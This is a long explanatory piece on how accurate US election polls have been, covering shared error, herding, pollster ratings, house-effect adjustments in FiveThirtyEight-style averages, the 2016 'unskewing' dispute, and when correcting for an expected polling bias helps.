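Tierney and Volfovsky used a hidden Markov model, in which true opinion moves a little at random each day but can't be observed directly before the election. Each poll's result is that day's true opinion plus the shared error and some noise. The election reveals true opinion, so the model works backwards from the result. Suppose the lead typically moves by half a point a day. Random movements partly cancel, so the lead will typically move by 1 point over 4 days and by 3 points over 36 days. A poll taken 36 days before the election is therefore weaker evidence about polling error than one taken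 4 days before, and the model gives it less weight. If opinion hardly moves in a race, early polls keep most of their weight.

In Florida in 2016, opinion moved towards Trump late in the campaign, and the last polls were fairly accurate. As Tierney and Volfovsky added earlier polls, the older model's estimated probability that the polls had overstated Clinton's support rose, while their own model's did not. Changing the number of days of polling included reversed the older model's estimate of which candidate the polls had favoured in 30% of presidential contests, compared with 17% for the new model.

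They concluded that earlier estimates of shared error were about 10% too large for presidential races and 25% too large for Senate races. A correction of that size would reduce the average shared error in Senate races from 4.2 points to about 3.4. The estimates of excess variance fell much further. But the new model still estimates that polls collectively overstated the Democrats' lead by about 4 points in both 2016 and 2020.

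The new model can make the opposite mistake. It assumes that the shared error stays constant throughout a campaign, so if one party's supporters stop answering polls for two weeks, as Democrats did after the first debate in 2012, it will treat the resulting change in the polls as a real shift in opinion. The true size of the shared error in past elections probably lies between the two sets of estimates.

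### The record from 1998 to 2024

Silver Bulletin's database begins in 1998 and covers polls from the last three weeks before elections for president, Congress and governor, as well as presidential primaries. Silver Bulletin's *So, how did the polls do in 2024?* puts the average absolute error since then at 5.9 points. For presidential elections, AAPOR gives the signed and absolute errors of polls from the last two weeks:

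| Year | Signed, national | Signed, state | Absolute, national | Absolute, state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | −3.3 | −1.7 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| 2004 | +1.4 | +1.1 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 2008 | −0.1 | +0.2 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 2012 | −3.0 | −1.9 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 2016 | +1.0 | +3.3 | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| 2020 | +3.7 | +4.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 2024 | +2.5 | +2.6 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

National polls had similar absolute errors in 2008 and 2024 (2.2 and 2.6 points), but averaging the polls would have helped far more in 2008. The errors that year cancelled almost completely, so the average would have been nearly perfect. In 2024 almost every poll was too favourable to Harris, so averaging would have reduced the error by only a tenth of a point.

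Across the seven elections, the typical signed error of the national polls was 2.5 points. A 95% margin of error for a national polling average would therefore be about 5 points either way, though seven elections give only a rough estimate. The figures also depend on which polls one counts. Earlier AAPOR reports put the national signed error in 2000 at −1.1 points instead of −3.3, mainly because they used only the final polls from a limited set of firms.

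The 2016 polls got their bad reputation mostly from state polls, which overstated Clinton's margin by 3.3 points, while national polls overstated it by only one. According to Bon and colleagues' summary of AAPOR's report on that election, late-deciding voters caused large errors in some key states. The report's other explanations were samples with too many college graduates, which some pollsters had not corrected, and Trump supporters who did not reveal their choice until late.

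After 2016, more pollsters weighted on education, but the errors grew in 2020. AAPOR's *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling* (2022) collected every publicly available state and national poll. It found that the polls had mainly misjudged the Republican share of the vote, and that pollsters' choices of method could not fully explain the error.

In 2024, state polls were more accurate than in any presidential election since 1944, with an average absolute error of 3.0 points, but they still tended to err in the same direction, toward Harris. In Michigan, 34 polls had Harris ahead by 1.0 point on average, and she lost by 1.4. In Florida, ten polls had Trump ahead by 6.8, and he won by 13.1. National polls had Harris's share almost exactly right but understated Trump's by 2.3 points. This could be because undecided voters chose Trump or because the polls reached too few of his supporters.

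In the midterms, by contrast, polls across all offices overstated the Democrats by only 0.1 points on average in 2018 and the Republicans by 0.6 in 2022. Trump was not on the ballot in either year. Correcting the 2022 polls by the same amount as the polls had missed in 2016 and 2020 would have made them several points worse. The direction of the error had also varied before 2016. According to Silver Bulletin, polls understated the Democrats in 2012 and the Republicans in 2014.

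With errors this large, a small lead in a single poll is a weak guide to who will win. In Silver Bulletin's database, candidates who led a poll by less than 3 points won only 56% of the time. Those who led by 3 to 6 points won almost 70% of the time, and those who led by 6 to 10 points won 86% of the time.

### Evidence from other countries

Polling errors in the United States are not unusual. In *Election Polling Errors across Time and Space*, Jennings and Wlezien collected more than 30,000 national polls from 351 elections in 45 countries between 1942 and 2017. They averaged the polls and measured the error in each party's share of the vote. The average error was close to 4 points about six months before an election and under 2 points by the day before.

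For the 220 elections with polls in the last week, the polling averages missed each party's share by 2.1 points on average. In the 16 countries where they had sample sizes, Jennings and Wlezien calculated that sampling alone would produce an error of 0.7 points. The actual error was 1.8 points. The ratio of the squares of these two numbers suggests that sampling caused only about 15% of the squared error. Averaging many polls would have reduced house effects too, so the polls probably shared much of the remaining error.

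*A Moving Target?* finds a similar pattern in Britain. Across 794 polls from the country's 21 post-war general elections, a substantial part of the variation in errors was between elections, meaning that polls as a group have good and bad years.

Jennings and Wlezien found no sign that polls are getting worse, even though response rates fell sharply. The average error was 2.1 points in the 1940s and 1950s and 2.0 after 2000, and in 11 countries with regular polling since 1977 it fell slightly. Better weighting and larger numbers of polls may have made up for the lower response rates.

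*Electoral predictors of polling errors*, which applies a version of the 2018 model to US Senate polls from 1990 to 2022, finds that the errors have become smaller but also more uniform. Averaging can remove less of an error that polls share, so a fall in error can help averages less than one might expect.

### Herding

One reason for uniform errors is herding, in which pollsters adjust or withhold results to avoid standing apart from other polls. They can do this without inventing data. The Florida experiment showed that sensible ways of weighting the same interviews can produce leads 5 points apart, so a firm with an unusual result can choose the version closest to other polls, or not publish. Either choice protects the firm from the embarrassment of a large miss.

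Herding can make individual polls more accurate but their average less accurate. Suppose ten firms each interview 800 people, and their results have only sampling error, which is about 3.5 points on the lead. If all ten publish what they found, the average has a typical error of 1.1 points. Now suppose the first firm does so, but each of the other nine publishes the midpoint between its own result and the first firm's. The typical error of those nine polls falls to 2.5 points, because each combines two samples. But the first sample now accounts for 55% of the average, so the average's typical error rises to 2.0 points. The nine polls also differ from one another only half as much as they would have without herding, which makes the average look more reliable even though it is much less accurate.

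Analysts usually detect herding by looking for polls that agree too closely. Random samples of 800 people in a tied race should produce leads with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, and house effects should increase that spread. If the published polls vary by much less, they can't be independent random samples.

Silver applied this idea to the 2014 Senate races. He found that polls moved closer to the average of other polls as the election approached, until they differed from it by less than sampling error alone should have produced. Four days before the 2024 election, he tested 249 recent polls of the seven swing states. In 193 of them, Trump and Harris were within 2.5 points of each other. Even if every state had been exactly tied, only about 55% of the polls, or about 137, should have shown a margin that small. Silver calculated the odds against getting 193 as 9.5 trillion to one.

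AAPOR's figures confirm that swing-state polls were unusually close together. In states with at least five polls in the last two weeks, the standard deviation of the leads was 2.3 points in 2024, compared with 3.3 in 2020 and 3.5 in 2016. Franklin & Marshall College Poll's *2024 Pennsylvania polling* gives the average margin of error of that state's polls as 3.4 points on a candidate's share, which implies a standard deviation of about 3.5 points on the lead. The swing-state polls had less than half the variance that random sampling would produce in polls of that size.

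But polls can also agree this closely without herding, because Silver's calculation treats them as simple random samples, and by 2024 many were not. Past-vote weighting is the best example. Suppose 15% of the sample did not vote in 2020 and now split evenly, while 95% of the people who voted for Biden or Trump will support the same party again. In an unweighted poll, most of the sampling error comes from interviewing too many Biden voters or too many Trump voters by chance. Past-vote weighting fixes the size of each group, so chance affects only how many past voters in the sample switched parties and how the new voters split. With 800 interviews, the standard error on the lead falls from 3.5 points to about 2.0. Honest pollsters using this method could easily produce the standard deviation of 2.3 that AAPOR found.

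AAPOR's reweighting of pollsters' raw interviews partly supports this explanation. Among samples that recorded the 2020 vote, the standard deviation of the errors was 5.2 points with demographic weights, and adding past vote brought it down to about 4.1. (The earlier figure of 4.0 for demographic weighting included samples with no record of the 2020 vote.)

AAPOR also tested for herding more directly. It compared each poll with two averages of other polls, one from the seven days before its release and one from the seven days after. A pollster who copies the others should be closer to the earlier average, because only those polls were available to copy. AAPOR found no such pattern overall, and only one firm was significantly closer to the earlier polls.

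This test is weak when opinion is stable. If the average is a tie both before and after a poll's release, a pollster who copied it will be equally close to both. The 2024 averages moved very little, so AAPOR's result is limited evidence that pollsters did not herd. Silver's test can show that polls agree too closely, but not why. Silver Bulletin still attributed some of the polls' low error in 2024 to herding. Past-vote weighting probably explains a good part of the agreement, and the published results can't show how much herding added.

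For someone reading an average, the cause matters less than its effect on the spread. If the 34 Michigan polls varied by the usual 2.3 points, an analyst who relied on that spread would give their average a margin of error of about 0.8 points, but the average missed by 2.4 points.

Earlier elections show the same thing, even though their polls did not agree unusually closely. In Bon and colleagues' estimates, the standard deviation of state polls stayed between 4.2 and 4.8 points on the lead from 2004 to 2016, while the average shared error rose from 1.8 points to 5.2. A reader could not have told from the spread of the 2016 polls that their average would miss by so much more than before.

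### Ann Selzer's last Iowa poll

Three days before the 2024 election, the Des Moines Register published a poll by Ann Selzer that had Harris ahead by 3 points in Iowa, a state that almost everyone expected Trump to win easily. He won it by 13, so the poll missed by 16 points. With 808 respondents, its margin of error on the lead was just under 7. Chance alone almost never produces an error that large, so something else must have gone wrong. Most likely, the people who answered were not representative of those who voted. Selzer weighted her polls lightly and did not adjust for past vote.

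Her record was a good reason to take the poll seriously. In 2020 her last Iowa poll showed Trump ahead by 7 points when most others showed a close race, and he won by 8. If she had withheld that result because it looked wrong, or adjusted it to match the others, readers would have missed the most accurate information available.

Suppose that in 2020 nine other polls had Trump ahead by 1 point. Adding Selzer's would have raised the average to 1.6, slightly closer to the result. If nine other polls in 2024 had him ahead by 8, adding hers would have lowered the average to 6.9, slightly further from the result. Nobody could have known in advance which of her two polls would be the accurate one. A pollster who publishes only results that agree with the average would have withheld both, and adds very little to the average.

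Selzer's light weighting was also valuable because it differed from what other pollsters did. If weighting to the 2020 vote had been badly misleading in 2024, the firms that relied on it would all have shared the same error, and hers would have been one of the few polls that could reveal it. That was a reason to include her poll in an average, but not to believe it over all the others. Silver Bulletin warns against treating any single poll as an "oracular gold standard," and still gave her firm a B+ after the election because of its long-term record.

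Trump sued Selzer over the poll. Pollsters already had reasons to avoid standing out, and a lawsuit gives them another.

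## How did FiveThirtyEight turn many polls into one estimate?

Silver treats an outlier, such as Selzer's last Iowa poll, the same way as any other poll in his averages. Rules he set before seeing the result determine how much it counts and how far to adjust it. The rules have changed since 2008, but the steps follow much the same order. Silver chooses which polls to include, weights them, corrects for house effects and draws a trend line through the results. His election forecasts then add more adjustments and an estimate of how wrong the polls might be.

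Some of the code behind Silver's 2026 forecast dates from 2010, according to Silver Bulletin's *FLIPR midterms model methodology*. Silver rebuilt most of the model in 2018 and revised it in 2022 and 2026. After Silver left FiveThirtyEight in 2023, Morris developed separate methods for the site, by then called 538. Morris's descriptions are useful here because they give exact formulas for steps that Silver describes mostly in words.

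### Which polls count, and for how much

Silver Bulletin tries to include every professional poll, even those campaigns release. It excludes pollsters it knows or suspects have faked data, polls that hobbyists run on services such as Google Surveys, and polls that give respondents leading information about the candidates before asking how they will vote. It also excludes estimates that a pollster has smoothed with a statistical model, as Gelman and colleagues did with the Xbox interviews.

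Some pollsters publish several versions of one poll. Silver Bulletin handles these by rule, so nobody has to decide which version looks right. For the generic ballot, it prefers likely voters to registered voters, and registered voters to all adults. If a pollster publishes results from two turnout models for the same group, Silver Bulletin averages the results.

Each poll's weight depends on its sample size, its age and the pollster's rating. Silver Bulletin's *2024 presidential election model methodology update* (2024) reduced the influence of sample size because it had predicted accuracy less well than sampling theory implies. In *How our Trump approval polling average works*, Morris (2025) capped samples at 5,000 and weighted polls by the square root of sample size, so a poll of 4,000 people counted twice as much as a poll of 1,000. This is close to the ideal weighting in the earlier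 example of two polls with house effects and a shared error.

The ten most prolific pollsters produced 58% of all polls in the 2016 campaign, according to 538 (2024), so a plain average could depend heavily on a few firms' methods. Morris multiplied each poll's weight by √(1/n), where n is the number of polls the firm released within 14 days. A firm with four polls then had twice the total weight of a firm with one, instead of four times. Silver Bulletin limits the total weight a firm can have in a given period and divides it among the firm's polls.

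Morris also multiplied each poll's weight by the square root of the pollster's rating divided by 3, the highest possible score. Suppose one poll has 1,600 respondents, comes from a firm with 3 stars and is that firm's only recent poll. Its weight is √1,600, or 40. Another has 900 respondents and comes from a firm with 1.5 stars that released two polls that fortnight. Its weight is 30 × √0.5 × √0.5, or 15. The first poll therefore counts for about 2.7 times as much as the second.

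### How a pollster earns its rating

Silver rated polling firms by their results and largely ignored their methods. Some races are much harder to poll than others, so simply averaging a firm's past errors would be unfair. FiveThirtyEight instead compared each firm's errors with those of other firms that had polled the same races. Its data notes, *Pollster ratings*, call the resulting score Advanced Plus-Minus. The score also adjusts for the type of election, the time left before the vote, the sample size, the closeness of the race and the number of other firms polling it. A negative score means the firm had smaller errors than other firms.

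Suppose a firm missed a Senate race by 3 points when other firms missed it by 5 on average, and missed a primary by 9 when others missed it by 10. Ignoring the other allowances, its scores are −2 and −1, which average −1.5. Another firm polled only a presidential race and missed it by 4 points when others missed it by 3, so its score is +1. The first firm gets the better rating even though its average error was 6 points and the second firm's was only 4.

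A pollster's past record is an imperfect guide, so Silver Bulletin also gives pollsters credit in its ratings for belonging to professional organizations that promote transparency. In January 2024, 538 began scoring each poll on ten kinds of disclosure, such as whether the pollster published the wording of the question. It also began to count a firm's bias as well as its error.

538's *What are the best pollsters in America?* (2024) found that firms that shared their data with an academic archive or belonged to AAPOR's transparency programme were more accurate than firms that did neither. The gap was more than 3.5 points in 2000 and about 1.8 points in 2022. However, 538 classified firms by their status in December 2023. An inaccurate pollster that closed in 2005 could not have joined AAPOR's programme, which did not exist yet, so the 2000 figure may exaggerate the value of transparency.

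The exact rankings are unreliable. Morris recalculated the 538 ratings 1,000 times, each with a random subset of each firm's polls, and many firms' ranks varied widely. The New York Times/Siena College poll had the best accuracy score in January 2024. After that year's election, Silver Bulletin put AtlasIntel first and raised OnMessage, a Republican firm, from B/C to A. By January 2026 the Washington Post was first among more than 500 pollsters, according to Marquette University's *Marquette Law School Poll again ranked No. 2* (2026). Differences between the two sites' methods explain some of this movement, but a single election can change a firm's grade.

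People argued about the ratings from the start. In 2008 Silver used early versions to tell readers which polls to take seriously, and called some pollsters "pretty awful," as Blumenthal recalled in HuffPost in 2010. When Blumenthal asked how useful the ratings were, Silver replied that pollsters' reputations had previously depended mostly on impressions. Good Authority's *On Pollster Ratings* (2010) sided with Silver, arguing that data are better than impressions, but doubted that any ratings could be a gold standard. Blumenthal later helped 538 design its transparency score.

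### Removing part of a house effect

Suppose a firm's polls are 3 points more Republican than other firms' polls from the same dates, and its latest poll shows a tie. If the 3 points are a real house effect, other firms would have found a Democratic lead of 3, and the analyst should adjust the poll to show that lead. But part of the difference may be chance, especially if the firm has published only one or two polls. Removing all 3 points would then move the poll too far toward the Democrats.

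Silver Bulletin therefore removes only a proportion, which rises with the number of people the firm has interviewed. It does not publish the exact formula, but a standard statistical one shows how this works. Using the symbols from the earlier example, where h is the typical house effect and e is the typical sampling error of one poll, the best proportion to remove after m polls is:

h²/(h² + e²/m)

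The numerator is the variance of real house effects, and e²/m is the variance that chance adds to the measured difference. With h at 2 points and e at 3.2, as before, the results are:

| Polls by the firm | Proportion removed | Points removed | Adjusted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 0.8 | Democrats +0.8 |
| 2 | 44% | 1.3 | Democrats +1.3 |
| 5 | 66% | 2.0 | Democrats +2.0 |
| 20 | 89% | 2.7 | Democrats +2.7 |

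This assumes that the analyst knows the other firms' average exactly. In practice, correcting each firm's polls changes the average, and so changes each firm's distance from it. Silver Bulletin therefore starts with an uncorrected average, measures each firm's distance from it, adjusts the polls and calculates a new average. It repeats these steps until the results stop improving. It also adjusts each party's share separately, because some firms consistently report more undecided voters than others.

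Silver Bulletin starts by assuming that generic-ballot polls with a partisan sponsor favour the sponsor's side by about 1.7 points, until the polling firm's own results show otherwise. The forecast model assumes a larger bias in polls of individual races, because campaigns' published polls have historically favoured their own candidate by about 4 points. Campaigns can keep a poll private if it shows them behind.

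### From old polls to today's opinion

Silver Bulletin draws its trend line with local polynomial regression. For each date, this method fits a short curve to the polls taken around then, giving the most weight to the nearest ones. A curve that follows every new poll closely moves with sampling error, but one that is too smooth misses real changes. Silver Bulletin therefore blends a version that responds quickly to new polls with one that responds more slowly, and sets how quickly each responds by testing which settings best predict the polls of the next two weeks. If one poll has a president's approval at 46% and the next has it at 43%, the average should be the best guess for the poll after that.

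State races may go months without a poll, so they need another adjustment. Suppose the last poll of a Senate race is from March, and Republicans have since gained 3 points on the generic ballot. The 2026 model adds part of those 3 points to the Republican's margin in the old poll. Silver found that a partial correction works better than a full one. In 2016 he called this kind of correction a trend-line adjustment.

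Polls of registered voters and polls of likely voters also measure different groups. The forecast model uses surveys for which pollsters publish both results to calculate how much the lead typically changes, then shifts the other registered-voter polls by a similar amount. In early August 2026, this increased the Democrats' lead on the generic ballot from about 6.5 points to about 8. Silver Bulletin's regular average does not include the adjustment, so the site was publishing both figures.

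Until 2024, the presidential model's starting assumption was that counting only likely voters would usually help Republicans. Silver dropped this assumption because Democratic voters had become more likely to turn out than Republican voters, and it was removed from the midterm model in 2026. FiftyPlusOne's *An updated generic ballot polling average for the election cycle* (2026) describes a more gradual approach, in which the likely-voter version is introduced a year before the election, gets half the weight in March and gets all of it by June.

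The midterm forecast also uses polls of individual races to adjust the national estimate. If the generic ballot has Democrats ahead by 8 points but polls of House and Senate races suggest a national lead of 4, the model's estimate is about 6. The default version also adds non-poll information, including fundraising and experts' ratings of each race.

### How much uncertainty to add

The shaded bands around two polling averages can mean different things. Silver Bulletin's bands show where it expects 90% of new polls to fall. The bands Morris introduced at 538 in 2025 show the uncertainty in the average itself and are much narrower. Neither type of band accounts for error that all the polls share, so neither shows how far the average might be from the election result.

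In January 2026, Silver's average had the Democrats 5.3 points ahead. He also gave a 95% range for the result, from a Democratic win by 11.0 points to a Republican win by 0.4 (MNI, 2026). That is 5.7 points either side of his average, slightly more than the 5 points implied by the record of national presidential polls.

A forecast converts the lead and its uncertainty into a probability. In Silver's example, a candidate leads by 3 points with a margin of error of 5 points. The standard deviation is 5/1.96, or 2.55 points, so her lead is 1.18 standard deviations. Assuming a normal distribution, she has an 88% chance of winning. If the margin of error doubles to 10 points with the same lead, her chance falls to 72%.

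To forecast many races at once, the model has to estimate how strongly their errors are correlated. It simulates the election 40,000 times. In each simulation, it draws one error for the whole country, one for each state and one for each race, as well as errors that affect particular groups, such as Hispanic voters. If seven states were all tied and their errors were independent, Trump would have a 1 in 128 chance of winning all seven. But in Silver Bulletin's 2024 forecast, a Trump sweep of the seven swing states was the most likely outcome and a Harris sweep the next most likely, because a shared error of ordinary size would have given all seven to the same candidate.

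### Simpler averages and more complicated ones

RealClearPolitics takes the plain mean of recent polls. It drops old polls, according to an explainer reposted in Viral Mama's *HuffPo says Nate Silver is “just guessing”* (2016). Anyone can check the arithmetic, but the average can move just because one poll has replaced another.

Even extreme outliers had little effect on Wang's median. In early November 2016, one poll had Clinton ahead by 20 points in Michigan. Wang (2016) reported in *Slow train coming* that her median lead was about 4.5 points. But Trump won Michigan by 0.2 points. The median was wrong because most of the other polls were wrong in the same direction.

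According to Princeton Election Consortium's *About Us*, Wang turned each median into a probability by estimating its standard error from the variation among the polls and calculating how many standard errors the lead was from zero. He never let the standard error fall below a set minimum, and the method is sensitive to that minimum. A 3-point lead gives a candidate a 99% chance of winning only if the typical error is below 1.3 points, about half the typical miss of national polling averages since 2000.

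Simon Jackman, a political scientist, developed a method that estimates opinion and house effects together. In its simplest form, it has two equations:

poll's lead = true lead that day + house effect + sampling error

true lead today = true lead yesterday + a small random change

A computer finds the daily leads and house effects that best fit all the polls. Tierney and Volfovsky's model of past polling errors has a similar structure, but they could work backwards from the election result. There is no result during a campaign, so the analyst has to assume something about the house effects, such as that they average zero.

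Strength In Numbers' *Democrats lead in House generic ballot polls by 2.3 points* (2025) credits Jackman's work as a model for its own average. Morris had earlier replaced 538's approval average with a single model. He explained that the old method, inherited from Silver, ran nearly a dozen steps in sequence. Each step could introduce an error, and it was hard to carry all that uncertainty through to the final figure. The new model estimated everything at once, including the effects of interviewing people by phone or online.

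In 2020 Merlin Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris built a larger model of this kind for The Economist, covering state and national polls. The model also tried to correct for periods when one party's supporters become more willing to respond, as Democrats did in September 2012. This correction uses information about pollsters' methods, which Silver's ratings mostly ignore. Polls weighted by party or past vote should be less affected by these shifts, so the model could compare them with other polls and adjust. The code notes listed on Ecosyste.ms include a version without the correction, so others can test how much it matters.

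### Do the extra steps improve accuracy?

The house-effect adjustment mainly helps an average follow changes in opinion. Suppose the Democrats' true lead stays at 4 points. One firm has no house effect, another leans 3 points towards the Democrats and a third leans 3 points towards the Republicans. In the first week, only the neutral and Democratic-leaning firms publish polls, and their average is 5.5, ignoring sampling error. In the second week, only the neutral and Republican-leaning firms publish, and the average is 2.5. A plain mean shows the lead falling by 3 points although nobody has changed their mind. Removing the house effects gives 4 points in both weeks.

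When there are many polls from many firms, the method of averaging them matters much less. The New Neo's *Did the national polls get it so very wrong?* quotes several averages of the national polls that Silver calculated two days before the 2016 election. Clinton's median lead was 2.5 points. Her lead was 2.6 points using only pollsters rated A-minus or better, and 2.3 using only live telephone polls. The highest figure, 3.5, came from the polls used to decide who could take part in the debates. She won the popular vote by about 2 points, so restricting the average to the best-rated pollsters did not make it more accurate.

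Silver writes in his methodology pages for 2024 and 2026 that he tested many of the settings on past data, but he does not report there how much accuracy each step adds. Testing the trend line on future polls also can't reveal an error that all the polls share.

A house-effect adjustment can move good polls further from the truth. In 2024 AtlasIntel and OnMessage overstated the Democrats by only 0.1 points on average, while most firms overstated them by much more. Adjusting these two firms' polls towards the rest would have made them less accurate. But an analyst could not have known that during the campaign, and in an ordinary year a firm whose results are far from the rest is more likely to be wrong than all the others are.

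Much of the benefit therefore probably comes from including many polls and limiting the influence of any one firm. That fits research on combining forecasts, in which simple averages often do as well as elaborate ones. In 2016, estimating the uncertainty made a much bigger difference than the choice of averaging method.

### Was Silver unskewing the polls?

On November 5, 2016, three days before the election, Ryan Grim of HuffPost accused Silver of unskewing the polls in Trump's favour. FiveThirtyEight was giving Trump a 35% chance of winning, while HuffPost's model gave Clinton 98%. Grim compared Silver to Dean Chambers and called the trend-line adjustment "merely political punditry dressed up as sophisticated mathematical modeling."

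By Grim's account, the adjustment took 0.2 points from Clinton and added 1.7 to Trump, cutting her national lead from 4.6 points to 2.7. He also complained that Silver's adjustments turned Clinton's 1-point lead in a late October Marist College poll of Florida into a 3-point Trump lead. Grim thought a model should simply use the numbers that pollsters publish.

In September, HuffPost (2016) explained that its average was a trend line from a Kalman filter, which estimates a changing quantity from noisy measurements, rather than an average in the usual sense. Its model assumed that opinion changes slowly, so a sudden swing had to last before it fully counted. Silver's model responded faster and updated old state polls. Both sites had to make an assumption about how quickly opinion changes.

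Silver replied on Twitter that he adjusted polls because "that's what works best empirically," The New Republic reported. A FiveThirtyEight article from around the time of that summer's party conventions, reposted on the forum Democratic Underground, had already described the adjustment, which is evidence that he hadn't invented it to help Trump. Nobody had polled Pennsylvania for two weeks, and Clinton's national lead had disappeared in the meantime, so the model moved the old Pennsylvania polls towards Trump. The same rule would have moved them towards Clinton if she had been gaining.

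Both Silver and Chambers applied one rule to every poll. But Chambers adjusted polls to match an untested target for party makeup, which nearly always helped Romney. Silver used the other polls to determine which way to adjust each one, so his adjustment could help either candidate.

On election morning, FiveThirtyEight gave Trump almost a 30% chance. Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP's *Unskewing the Election* (2016) lists the others at the time, including 16% from The Upshot, just under 2% from HuffPost and less than 1% from Wang's site. Votamatic (2016) argued that FiveThirtyEight's figure was higher because it trusted the polls less, and not because it read them as better for Trump. A rough calculation suggests that both mattered. It treats the election as a national vote and uses typical errors of 2.3 and 5 points, chosen because they roughly reproduce the two sites' final probabilities:

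| Clinton's lead | Chance of winning if the typical error is 2.3 points | Chance of winning if the typical error is 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6, without the adjustment | 98% | 82% |
| 2.7, with the adjustment | 88% | 71% |

The trend-line adjustment alone lowers Clinton's chance from 98% to 88%, and the larger error alone lowers it from 98% to 82%. The real models added up states instead of using the national vote, so these figures are only rough estimates of how much each assumption contributed.

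Grim had pointed out that the polls missed in the same direction in 2012 and 2014, and that such errors were as likely to help Clinton as Trump. That is a good reason not to move the estimate towards Trump, but the possibility of a shared error also makes a 98% forecast too confident. Allowing for errors in both directions raises Trump's chances, because Clinton was already expected to win and only an error in his favor could change the result.

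After Trump won, Grim apologized to Silver and said there had been "far more uncertainty than we were accounting for," according to Mediaite's *HuffPo Staffer Apologizes to Nate Silver* (2016). The result favoured FiveThirtyEight, which had given a Trump win about 16 times the probability that HuffPost had. It was weaker evidence about the trend-line adjustment. Clinton's popular-vote lead of about 2 points was closer to 2.7 than to 4.6, but in Florida, which Trump won by 1.2 points, the adjusted Marist poll missed by 1.8 points, only slightly less than the original's 2.2.

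Silver's reply rebuts the charge that he chose the correction for its result, but his method still depends on judgment. He decides which polls to ban, how fast the trend line should move and which firms to treat as partisan. For example, Silver Bulletin classifies Rasmussen Reports and Trafalgar Group as partisan because they have worked with Republican campaigns without fully disclosing it. The reasons may be good, but the decision shifts the average in a predictable direction.

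The change to the likely-voter assumption in 2024 is a harder case. Silver made it in June, during the campaign, when Biden was still the Democratic candidate. He published the change before the election and acknowledged that it helped Biden. He cited Democrats' strong results in special elections and the polls that published both kinds of result, and he let new polls override the starting assumption. An aggregator with a preferred candidate could still find plausible reasons for a series of such changes, although publishing the rules makes this easier to detect.

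### Partisan polls in the averages

A campaign or a sympathetic pollster might try to move an average by publishing many favourable polls. Critics accused Republican-leaning firms of doing this after the 2022 midterms, when the "red wave" that some observers had expected did not happen. The New Republic reported that the argument returned in 2024, when people asked whether aggregators should include these firms at all.

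The 2022 polls give the theory little support as a general account. Across all offices, they overstated Republicans by only 0.6 points on average, so even if partisan polls caused the whole error, it was small. Errors may still have been larger in a few Senate races, where partisan polls could distort a plain mean more than an average that adjusts for house effects.

In 2024, Silver Bulletin found that Harris led by 3.0 points in all the polls, by 2.0 in those from Republican-aligned firms and by 3.4 in the rest. Leaving out the Republican-aligned firms would have moved an unadjusted average by only 0.4 points, and the difference almost disappeared after weighting and house-effect adjustments. Split Ticket's *Are GOP-Leaning Pollsters Biasing The Averages?* (2024) found the same with its own average: nonpartisan polls looked no better for Democrats than the full set. 538 also found that new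 pollsters were no more prolific than in earlier campaigns and that a smaller share of congressional polls was partisan.

Trump then did better than the polls had suggested, so excluding Republican-leaning firms would have made the averages slightly less accurate. In 2022, when the polls as a whole overstated Republican support, excluding those firms would probably have helped. Adjusting their polls lets the aggregator keep whatever the polls show about changes in opinion while removing most of their usual lean.

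The adjustment for partisan polls depends on having enough other polls to compare them with. In a Senate race with six partisan polls and one independent poll, the aggregator must rely heavily on the assumed 4-point bias, or on how the same firms compared with others in other races. The adjustment would also fail if independent pollsters shifted their results towards an average that partisan polls had already moved, because the partisan firms would no longer appear to lean.

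## Can anyone tell in advance which way the polls will err?

Published polls can't reveal a lean that they all share, so anyone correcting for one has to predict it from something else, usually past misses or an argument about who is missing from the samples. Morris (2020), in *How not to “unskew” the polls*, called the theory behind such corrections "completely fine" but warned that correcting polls to inflexible partisan benchmarks usually fails. Even a correction in the right direction can fail if it is too big.

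### How large a correction can be

Suppose the polls show the Democrats ahead by 6 points. A reader thinks they overstate that lead by 4 points and corrects it to 2.

| Actual Democratic lead | Error of the polls | Error after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 1 | 5 |

If the Democrats win by 5 points, the reader was right that the polls overstated them, but the 4-point correction still made the estimate worse. That correction helps only if the polls overstate the Democrats by more than 2 points.

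Let x be the polls' error in the supposed direction and c the size of the correction. The corrected error is x − c, and its square is x² − 2cx + c². This is smaller than x² only if 2cx is larger than c², so x must exceed c/2. The correction therefore reduces the error only if the polls err in the supposed direction by more than half the size of the correction.

National polling averages have typically missed by about 2.5 points. If such errors follow a bell curve and favour neither party, a 4-point correction chosen without any information improves the estimate about 21% of the time, and a 1-point correction about 42% of the time. If the reader instead knew that polls in elections like this one overstate the Democrats by 2 points on average, with the same 2.5-point spread around that average, the best possible correction would be to subtract 2 points. That would still make the estimate worse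 in about one election in three.

Over many elections, applying a correction c to polls with actual error x changes the average squared error by the average of c² minus twice the average of cx. Suppose that the actual error rises by b points for each point of correction, apart from variation unrelated to the correction. The change is then (1 − 2b) times the average of c², so the squared error falls only if b is more than one half. If b is 0.4, the corrections contain information about the error, but applying them in full increases the average squared error. It is best to apply the fraction b of each correction, in this case 40%.

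### Do past misses predict the next one?

In August 2026 the Republican pollster Patrick Ruffini published a chart of August polls in Senate races from the last four election cycles. The polls had overstated Democrats by about 6 points on average compared with the November results, and about 70% had erred in that direction. Readers asked Morris whether the current polls were overstating Democrats too.

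Morris (2026), in *Are the polls overestimating Democrats again?*, extended the comparison back to 1998. For each competitive Senate race, he averaged the polls from the 45 days to the end of August and compared that average with the result. He then used the average August error of the previous four cycles to predict the error in the next cycle. This rule got the direction right in 10 of 14 elections and missed the size of the error by 2.5 points on average. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 10 of 14 right about 9% of the time, so the record is suggestive but not strong evidence that the rule works.

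Some of the misses were large. Judging by the previous four cycles, the 2014 polls should have understated Democrats by 2 points. That year's August polls instead overstated them by 7, so adding 2 points to the Democrats would have increased the error to 9. In 2016 the same rule suggested almost no error, but the August polls were off by nearly 6 points.

Morris also fitted a line through the 14 elections. Its slope was 0.57, so each extra point of past lean came with a little over half a point of lean in the next election. If the corrections were typically 3 points and the August polls typically missed by 5, correcting in full would have reduced the typical error to 4.9 points, and applying 57% of each correction would have reduced it to 4.7.

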